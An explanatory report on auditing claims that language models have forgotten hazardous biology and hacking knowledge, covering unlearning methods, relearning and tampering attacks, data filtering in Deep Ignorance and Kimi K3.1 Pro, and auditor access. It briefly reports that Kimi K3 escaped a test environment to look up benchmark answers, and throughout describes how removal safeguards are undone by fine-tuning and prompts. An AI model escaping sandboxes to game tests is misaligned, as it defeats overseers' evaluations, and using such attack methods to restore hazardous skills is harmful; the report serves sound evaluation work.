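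averaged over the tokens. Here u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, c is a number that makes the target large, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving the rest. The hazardous text consisted of biology papers and of passages about hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The harmless text came from Wikipedia. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, and the later layers can't make sense of the oversized activations they receive.

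Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber security | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 52.4% → 25.9% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 57.2% → 22.3% |
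| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 50.0% → 34.3% |

These were impressive results in 2024. Scores on the hazardous questions fell close to guessing, while general knowledge barely changed except in virology. There, two of the models lost practically everything the exam could measure, including introductory material that a medical student would need. The researchers didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to the model.

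An overall MMLU score can miss this kind of damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) used an automated search to find harmless questions that unlearned models could no longer answer sensibly. On those questions, the average score fell from 7.7 before unlearning to 1.0 after, although scores on standard exams differed only modestly. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures don't show how common such failures are. An auditor checking for side effects should still ask questions close to the removed topic.

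### Low scores and rephrased questions

A low WMDP score shows that the model doesn't pick the right option when asked directly. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and points out that the model may choose wrongly because it lost the knowledge, because the method only changed the ranking of the four options, or because the model can no longer write coherent text. Some methods with the same multiple-choice score performed very differently when the models had to write out their answers.

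After a successful removal, a model should score about the same as guessing, so a score far below that also suggests the information is still there. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) looked at which of two answers a model favoured in its internal layers after a common unlearning method was applied. The model favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing the opposite answer each time would give the right one about 80% of the time, so the model clearly still had the information.

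Rephrasing the questions makes the test harder to pass. Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. The model may fail to name her birthplace when asked directly, but still name the river that runs through the city where she was born. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that for five unlearning methods, including RMU, indirect questions recovered more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge than direct ones did on most of the models tested. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

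RMU resisted one automated attack, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model answer. The attack worked on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the model treated with RMU still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, Li and colleagues tried this on only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. Li and a partly different team later got past RMU with handwritten prompts.

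An auditor who tries many prompts without eliciting the dangerous knowledge has learned that those prompts don't work. This is useful because most users will only type prompts, but nobody can try every prompt. Testing prompts also doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed from the weights or only became harder to elicit.

### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave this distinction a precise form. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the fact if

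I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. If the weights still depend on the answer but the model no longer gives it, the knowledge is hidden.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They randomly divided 785 facts that a model had supposedly unlearned into five equal groups, trained the model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They chose the facts so that knowing some wouldn't help anyone guess the others. A model that had really lost the facts in the fifth group should still score no better than chance on them, whereas a model with a general tendency to suppress such answers might lose that tendency during the training and start answering correctly.

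They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, on an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The facts came from general exams, a list of dated events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After the extra training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, since a model that had lost everything would still score 25%. If the original scored 70%, an unlearned model with 88% of that accuracy would score about 62%, which means it recovered about 81% of the original's accuracy above guessing.

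The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly before removing them. For these, two of the methods recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. Facts from a brief late stage of training may be easier to remove than facts from the main training run, so a developer that demonstrates its removal method on newly taught facts could make the method look much more effective than it is.

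This test is especially useful to an auditor because it doesn't require a second model trained without the dangerous material. The facts are independent, so a model that never learned them should score close to guessing on the fifth group. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model that had never been taught the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2%.

However, the test can't prove removal. If a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not bring back the rest. The test also works only for facts that are independent of each other. An ability such as programming can't be divided into independent pieces, and neither can much of what an attacker would need.

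Researchers define "erased" differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay the same. It classes knowledge removed by RMU as erased, while accepting that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the same knowledge is hidden. A regulator that reads "erased" in a developer's report should therefore ask whether anyone tried to restore the knowledge by changing the weights.

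### Tests that modify the model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much difference this makes. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights and saved versions at several strengths, 65 models in all. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six changing the model's activations or weights. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the original model and the best version from each of four methods, with a separate score for conversation quality.

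| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best modification | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

An auditor limited to prompts would probably have approved representation rerouting, since the best prompt attack raised the model's score by only two points. Changing the weights raised it by 40 points. The only method in the table that resisted modification left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

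The fine-tuning attacks were also quick, each taking at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with RMU by training it on as few as ten unrelated examples. They concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

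Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests of this kind put so much new information into the model that they may teach it the material again, which would make a successful removal look like a failure. This could have affected some of the attacks by Che and colleagues, which used biology papers of the kind the questions were based on. But one step of training can hardly teach a model enough biology to gain 25 points, and ten unrelated examples can't teach it any. The objection is much stronger against tests that train the model for a long time on the forbidden topic.

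### Comparison with a model that never had the knowledge

Any capable model can learn biology from enough biology papers, so relearning alone is weak evidence that an unlearned model still had the knowledge. The auditor needs to compare how much training the unlearned model takes with how much a similar model that never had the knowledge takes. Suppose the unlearned model gets back to 60% on WMDP after training on 100 examples. If a similar model trained without the dangerous texts needs 10,000 examples to reach the same score, most of the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model's weights. If the comparison model needs only 120, the removal worked almost as well as filtering out the texts before training.

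Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this comparison with small models they could train from scratch. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they later taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

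This is a serious problem for audits based on outputs. The imitating model behaved like a model that had never been trained on Korean, which is the goal of approximate unlearning, yet it had kept much of its Korean. It would probably have passed Google's relative test, described earlier, if the auditor had compared only outputs. The difference appeared only after the models were trained further.

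The result of an audit also depends on the training settings. Some methods are designed to slow further training, so an auditor who tries only a few settings may wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on WMDP biology. Some slowed relearning, but only under certain settings, and none prevented it when the researchers tried a wide enough range of settings. An auditor should therefore report the smallest amount of training that restored the ability in any attempt, and search just as hard for the fastest way to teach the comparison model.

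For a large commercial model, the comparison model is again too expensive to train. An auditor could use Deeb and Roger's test for separate facts and make the full comparison only on smaller models. But the October 2025 survey found that researchers had mostly tested unlearning on models with fewer than ten billion weights, so there is little evidence about whether those results hold for the much larger models that regulators worry about most.

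### Stronger removal methods

Lee and colleagues also found a promising way to remove knowledge, which is to apply an ordinary unlearning method and then distill the result. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Companies already do this to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. A student that started with random weights relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained without the material. The student learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it cannot pick up knowledge that never appears in them.

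Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it, and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

where α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights) and β sets the size of the noise. A larger α makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. For a model that cost €100 million to train, that would still be €60 million to €80 million. The main saving is in labelling, since the developer has to label only about 0.01% of the training data as dangerous or harmless.

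Those results come from small models that had learned Korean or arithmetic. On WMDP, UNDO made a Google model with two billion weights more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU score. The researchers suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. This is plausible, but nobody should rely on UNDO for a large model until someone has tested it with more distillation.

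Other methods try to make the unlearned model more stable. According to the 2026 survey, NPO, a common method that trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely, leaves the weights where small changes undo the unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a protective step to NPO and tests it on Zephyr-7B. With NPO alone, further training on 60 hazardous samples raised the WMDP biology score from 26% to 63%, about what Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. With the protective step, the score reached only 36% after the same training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports that its own addition reduces recovery on Deeb and Roger's test. It compares versions that had the same score before the attack, which is fairer than comparing gains from different starting points.

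These are real improvements over RMU. But 60 samples is a small attack, and a determined attacker can use more samples or try other settings. Lee and colleagues increased the amount of training and found that several earlier methods designed to resist relearning did much worse.

A developer can also prepare for removal during training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to steer what a model learns from dangerous text into a chosen set of weights, which the developer can then delete. Even after retraining on two hazardous examples, a model with 700 million weights had a loss on hazardous biology 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The 0.182 rise means the model gave each correct token about 17% less probability on average, which is a fairly small effect. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) improves on the method and finds that what a model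 learns from unlabelled dangerous text also tends to end up in the chosen weights. Neither method can help with a model already trained in the usual way.

### Interfaces and public weights

Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and let customers use the model only through an interface, so customers can't run 16 steps of training on the weights themselves. If the company lets them fine-tune a model, it can reapply the unlearning before anyone uses the result. It can also watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, and give virologists whose identity it has checked access to the full model. Deeb and Roger accept that a developer may not need to remove knowledge completely, because hiding it well enough may be sufficient for safety.

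This is a good argument for a model that stays behind an interface, but it depends on no prompt recovering the removed ability, which is hard to establish by trying prompts. Tests that modify the model can help here too. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60 of the 65. If an auditor with access to the weights can't restore an ability by fine-tuning, a customer with only prompts will probably fail as well. But an auditor's success doesn't show that a customer would succeed, so a company could reasonably argue that a poor result on this test overstates the risk from its customers.

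The argument fails once the weights are public. Anyone who downloads them can remove the filters and train the model further, and the developer can't see this happening or stop it by closing an account. People without the skill to do this can download a version that someone else has restored. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on hacking texts until its cybersecurity score recovered, and concluded that RMU doesn't protect open models against relearning. A private model would be equally vulnerable if someone stole its weights.

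The risk from open models is greater because they are only several months behind the best private ones, according to *TamperBench* (2026). A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own interface within hours but can't recall weights that people have already copied. An auditor therefore has to test an open model before its release, with full access to the weights, and allow for attacks invented later. A low WMDP score and a long list of prompts that failed to elicit dangerous knowledge would be poor evidence that the model is safe to release. The auditor should measure how much training restores the ability and compare that with how much a model without the dangerous knowledge would need.

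## Leaving dangerous material out of training: Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Training-data filtering means finding and discarding dangerous material before training, so that the developer doesn't have to remove it from the model afterwards. This avoids the main problem with unlearning, because the filtered model is itself the model trained without the data. A regulator still has to check separately that the developer discarded the material and that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A research project from 2025 and a commercial model from October 2026 suggest that discarding the material doesn't guarantee that the model will lack the ability.

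### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design as a Pythia model of that size.

Deep Ignorance describes a filter with two stages. For the first, an existing language model was used to list terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 biology documents published with the WMDP benchmark. Software then searches every training document for these terms. More than 90% of documents contain too few of them to be flagged, and the filter keeps these without further review. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimates how likely each flagged document is to be hazardous. The filter discards those above a threshold. For example, the word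 search might flag a leaflet on hospital hygiene, but the classifier might score it low enough to keep.

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, less than 1% of the computation used for training. The share should be even smaller for a larger model trained on the same data, since the amount of filtering doesn't depend on the model's size. A developer therefore can't easily claim that filtering is too expensive.

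Every model, including an unfiltered one for comparison, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included more instructional and specialised material. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A milder version used the classifier in the second phase and discarded only 4.96% of that phase's documents, so almost half of those flagged by the word search were kept.

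A model can do well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions, in which they present each answer to the model separately and compare the probabilities it assigns.

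On the second test, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking. That method is applied after training and scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Filtering caused no apparent loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

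However, Deep Ignorance left virology and medical genomics out of its general-knowledge tests because these subjects overlap so much with WMDP. This is a reasonable way to separate harmless knowledge from the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out, but it leaves untested the subjects that a filter discarding one document in 12 is most likely to damage. A regulator concerned about side effects should also ask for the virology score, since RMU's damage to virology barely affected overall exam scores.

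### Further training and open-book questions

The filtered models were much harder to retrain than unlearned ones. Earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the WMDP biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and found substantial resistance throughout. They reported a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, as one would expect if those models had never learned the material.

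Still, each of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about €100 if renting a processor costs €3 an hour. A well-funded group could afford thousands of times as much. The experiment shows that restoring knowledge costs far more when it was left out of training than when it was removed by unlearning, but it doesn't show that the cost would stop a determined attacker.

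The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data to make the models even harder to retrain. This had no convincing benefit, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit hints in the questions. If so, an auditor can't assume that a higher score means a model has learned something dangerous.

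A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models fail these questions even with the abstract in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. But no model, including those with both defences, withstood an attack that combined further training with abstracts in the prompt.

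O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right abstract could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when a single abstract contains the answer, but less so when an agent can search hundreds of papers and assemble a procedure that a novice could not have put together. A regulator should therefore test a filtered model with web search both on and off. The model's ability to use papers it retrieves can also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give vetted virologists access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

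### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, applied filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as this added training increased. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

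Because Moonshot planned to publish the weights, it removed the security material from both sources and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security material left in. The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

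*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. The table shows these scores alongside two measures from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, published in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). A dash means these sources give no score.

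| Model | Moonshot's own test | CyberGym-E2E-AA | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 58% | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 95% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | – | 57% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot could also accurately say that filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the first description is more relevant to someone whose software is under attack.

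Even the difference of 9.5 points may be partly chance. The four scores on Moonshot's test exactly match 7, 19, 17 and 18 tasks solved out of 21, though they would also fit a test of 42 or 63 tasks, or some much longer ones. If there were only 21 tasks, the filtered version solved two fewer than the unfiltered one, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much. A regulator should ask how many tasks there were and whether the result holds when the developer repeats the test.

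Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to other models, so whether Moonshot kept to it depends on which models and tests one uses. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The model scored lower than DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's own test but higher on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index. Maier objects that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models, because it rests on an internal benchmark.

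Artificial Analysis tested the model at launch, before the weights were public. The results confirm that the released model is good at hacking and much better than K3, but they can't show what the filtering achieved, because Artificial Analysis didn't test the unfiltered version.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so outsiders can now run the model, though not on a home computer. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the storage needed at about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression. Government testers could repeat the tests they ran on the previous model, K3. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the open model that had been the most capable at such work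 in June, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A new ExploitBench score would show how much more dangerous K3.1 Pro is than K3, without relying on Moonshot's figures. It wouldn't isolate the filter's effect, because K3.1 Pro also had much more training. The testers would also have to keep the model from looking up the answers. Constantin notes that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

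### Why hacking may survive filtering

Many WMDP questions ask for specialised facts, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. A model can't work out these results by reasoning alone, because they were found by experiment. If the developer removes every document that reports a result from the training data, the model has no other way to learn it.

Hacking depends much more on general skill. To exploit a vulnerability, a model has to read code, work out how the program handles memory, and notice what happens when an input is longer than the programmer expected. It needs the same abilities to fix the vulnerability. Moonshot kept the coding tasks because customers want a model that can program, and Maier observes that the model learned to hack from the broad coding data, though no one set out to teach it. Removing much more of this ability would probably make the model a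 worse programmer.

A model can also learn from its mistakes during an attack. If an exploit fails, often with an error message, the model can change the code and try again. A question about which mutation is right gives no such feedback to a model that doesn't know the answer.

But the two projects differ in more than their subject, so their results don't cleanly compare biology with hacking. Moonshot's test was effectively open-book, since the model received the source code and a hint, and the filtered biology models also did well when they had the relevant text. Deep Ignorance filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot began with K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and filtered only the data added later. K3.1 Pro is also about 400 times larger than the Deep Ignorance models.

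A regulator could find out how much the type of test matters by using both types in biology and cybersecurity. It could ask the two versions of K3.1 Pro closed-book questions about old vulnerabilities, which depend more on memory than on programming. If filtering mainly removes facts, the gap between the versions should be wider on these questions than on the exploit test. The regulator could also give a filtered biology model a long planning task with reference material, because the WMDP results alone don't show that such a model would be useless to someone building a weapon.

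Even if Moonshot proved to a regulator that it had removed every security document, the released model would still solve four-fifths of the tasks. A low score also isn't evidence that a developer removed anything. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got only about half of the WMDP biology questions right, because it was small and the researchers stopped training it early.

### What a regulator could check

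Developers have published little about their filters. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data. None had said precisely what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged whether it had worked. Moonshot has since published results with and without its filter, which is more than most, but Maier found no information about the training data in its announcement. *Deep Ignorance* is much more open, with its filtering code, data and models all released, including the unfiltered model. A company could reasonably refuse to publish all this but still show it to a regulator.

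The filter's code is the easiest part to inspect. A regulator can read the list of terms and look for gaps. The *Deep Ignorance* filter keeps any document that contains only one listed term and doesn't pass it to the classifier, so a dangerous text might get through if it is in Finnish or uses a laboratory's private abbreviations. The regulator can test this by running such documents through the filter. It also needs evidence that the developer used this filter on the model's training data. A cryptographic commitment to the dataset before training would stop the developer from presenting a cleaner dataset later.

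Next, the regulator could read samples of both the documents the filter kept and those it rejected. The rejected sample shows how much harmless material the developer lost and whether the filter targeted the right subject. Inspectors should probably read the rejected documents at the developer's premises and not take copies, because the filter has gathered the most dangerous documents in the dataset into one collection.

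The kept sample gives only a weak estimate of how much the filter missed. Suppose experts read 3,000 documents chosen at random from the kept data and find nothing dangerous. As with the earlier sample of 3,000 people, the regulator can be 95% confident only that no more than about 0.1% of the kept documents are dangerous. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still be a million dangerous ones. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total a billion tokens, more than three times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models.

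A developer that hadn't filtered its data might pass this test. If a billion unfiltered documents included 500,000 dangerous ones, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none about 22% of the time. To reduce the maximum number of dangerous documents that could be in the dataset from a million to 1,000, experts would have to read three million documents without finding a dangerous one. They would also have to recognise every dangerous document they read. If they recognised only 80% and found none in a sample of 3,000, the dataset could still contain up to 1.25 million.

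The regulator can learn much more by starting with documents that it knows to be dangerous. Suppose it collects 300 and the filter catches them all. It can then be 95% confident that the filter misses no more than about 1% of similar documents. If the original data contained 500,000 such documents, at most about 5,000 would remain. This estimate only covers documents like those the regulator collected, which will tend to be well-known papers in English, and a filter is most likely to miss obscure ones. The regulator also has to keep the list secret until the test, or the developer could add those 300 documents to its filter. To help find other misses, the regulator could sample documents that the classifier kept but nearly rejected, since these are more likely to be dangerous than documents picked at random.

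These checks cover the data, but to measure the filter's effect on the model's abilities, the regulator needs a comparison model that is identical except that it was trained on the unfiltered data. Moonshot's experiment suggests that this is feasible even for a very large model if the developer filters data only in the later stages of training, because both versions can start from the same weights. The regulator should choose the tests itself, include attempts to restore the ability through further training, and give both versions the same tools and number of tries.

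If the developer filtered the data from the start, the regulator would probably have to settle for comparing two small models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. This would identify a filter that does nothing, but it may reveal little about abilities that appear only in much larger models, which could well include hacking.

A full-size comparison model is also a security risk, because it is the more dangerous version that the developer decided not to release, and someone could steal it. The developer would have to guard it during the tests and destroy it afterwards. The regulator would then have to verify the destruction, with the same difficulties as in the Everalbum case.

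## What outside evaluators are allowed to see: METR at Anthropic and the EU's powers

A regulator needs either the developer's permission or the legal power to demand access before it can read the documents a filter rejected or train a model further. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wrote that, as far as the public knew, developers of leading private models had given auditors only black-box access and a few documents. By late 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had given a team of outside evaluators desks in its offices, and the European Commission could fine developers for refusing access.

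### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish access to the model from "outside-the-box" access, which is access to information about how the developer built and deployed it, such as training data, code and internal test results. They place several grey-box levels between black-box and white-box access. At these levels, the auditor gets limited internal information such as token probabilities. The table applies a more detailed version of this scheme to removal claims.

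| Access | What an auditor could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Whether the prompts tried produce Ines Moreau's phone number or dangerous instructions | Whether a filter is hiding them |
| Queries with safeguards off | Whether the model itself produces them | Whether other prompts would work |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model is to produce her number after a given prompt | Which document the model learned it from |
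| Permission to train further | How much training restores a capability | How much a model without the knowledge would need |
| Weights and activations | Whether stronger attacks find knowledge inside the model | Which data produced the weights |
| Training data and records | Whether her page is in the data, and whether the developer ran the filter or unlearning method | Data and models the developer didn't declare |
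| Staff interviews | Where unrecorded copies might be, and how the developer chose the forget set | Anything staff have forgotten or won't disclose |

More of one kind of access doesn't make up for an auditor's lack of another. An auditor can't use full access to the weights to check whether the forum page is still in an archive, or use perfect training records to check whether the model can infer Ines's epilepsy.

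Letting evaluators query the model with its safeguards off is probably the easiest improvement on ordinary query access, since it exposes an output filter without revealing any weights. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

For dangerous capabilities, permission to train the model further matters most, because a few training steps restored much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed from the models described earlier. The auditor also needs help with fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues note depends on code and settings that developers often refine over weeks or months. An auditor starting from scratch might fail to restore a capability just because the settings were poor, then wrongly report that it was gone. Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors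 both the old and new weights when a developer claims to have fixed a flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because the answers come from the actual system under audit and reflect how it behaves in practice. Deeper access doesn't replace this check, so an auditor who examines weights on an isolated server should put the same questions to that model and to the public chatbot. If the answers differ in ways that filters and settings can't explain, the developer may be serving a different model.

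### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR is an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigation did not cover the removal of data or capabilities, but its terms are a useful precedent because a removal audit would need similar access to internal records and staff.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly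 Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to use the unreleased models. METR worked from records and interviews, which correspond to the last two rows of the table.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish this conclusion, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among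 the missing material.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, though they still have to rely on METR's judgment. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

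On the same terms, an auditor might be able to tell the public that it had found no copy of Ines's page, but not which servers it had searched. That would still be better evidence than Everalbum's sworn statement, because someone outside the company would have looked. But nobody else could judge whether the search was thorough. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by requiring the full report for itself and letting the developer redact only the public version.

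Developers don't always redact this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR exercise on the risks of AI agents used inside the companies, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The redactions may have been heavier this time because Anthropic's research methods are worth more to competitors. If so, developers could also redact heavily in audits of removal, because a list of data sources or a filter's rules can be commercially valuable, and the list of sources might also help people who want to sue.

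A greater weakness of voluntary access is that the developer can withdraw it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. In a removal audit, a developer could similarly show its training records and then refuse a search of its backups. An auditor with only voluntary access could report the refusal but couldn't overrule it.

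Even so, METR learned things that the public documents didn't reveal. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the effect of AI on its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor of a removal claim should look for the same kind of gap, such as a public statement that a model has "forgotten" something when internal tests can sometimes still recover it.

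Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic also said it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge makes access more likely, but it doesn't give a regulator the right to see a particular file.

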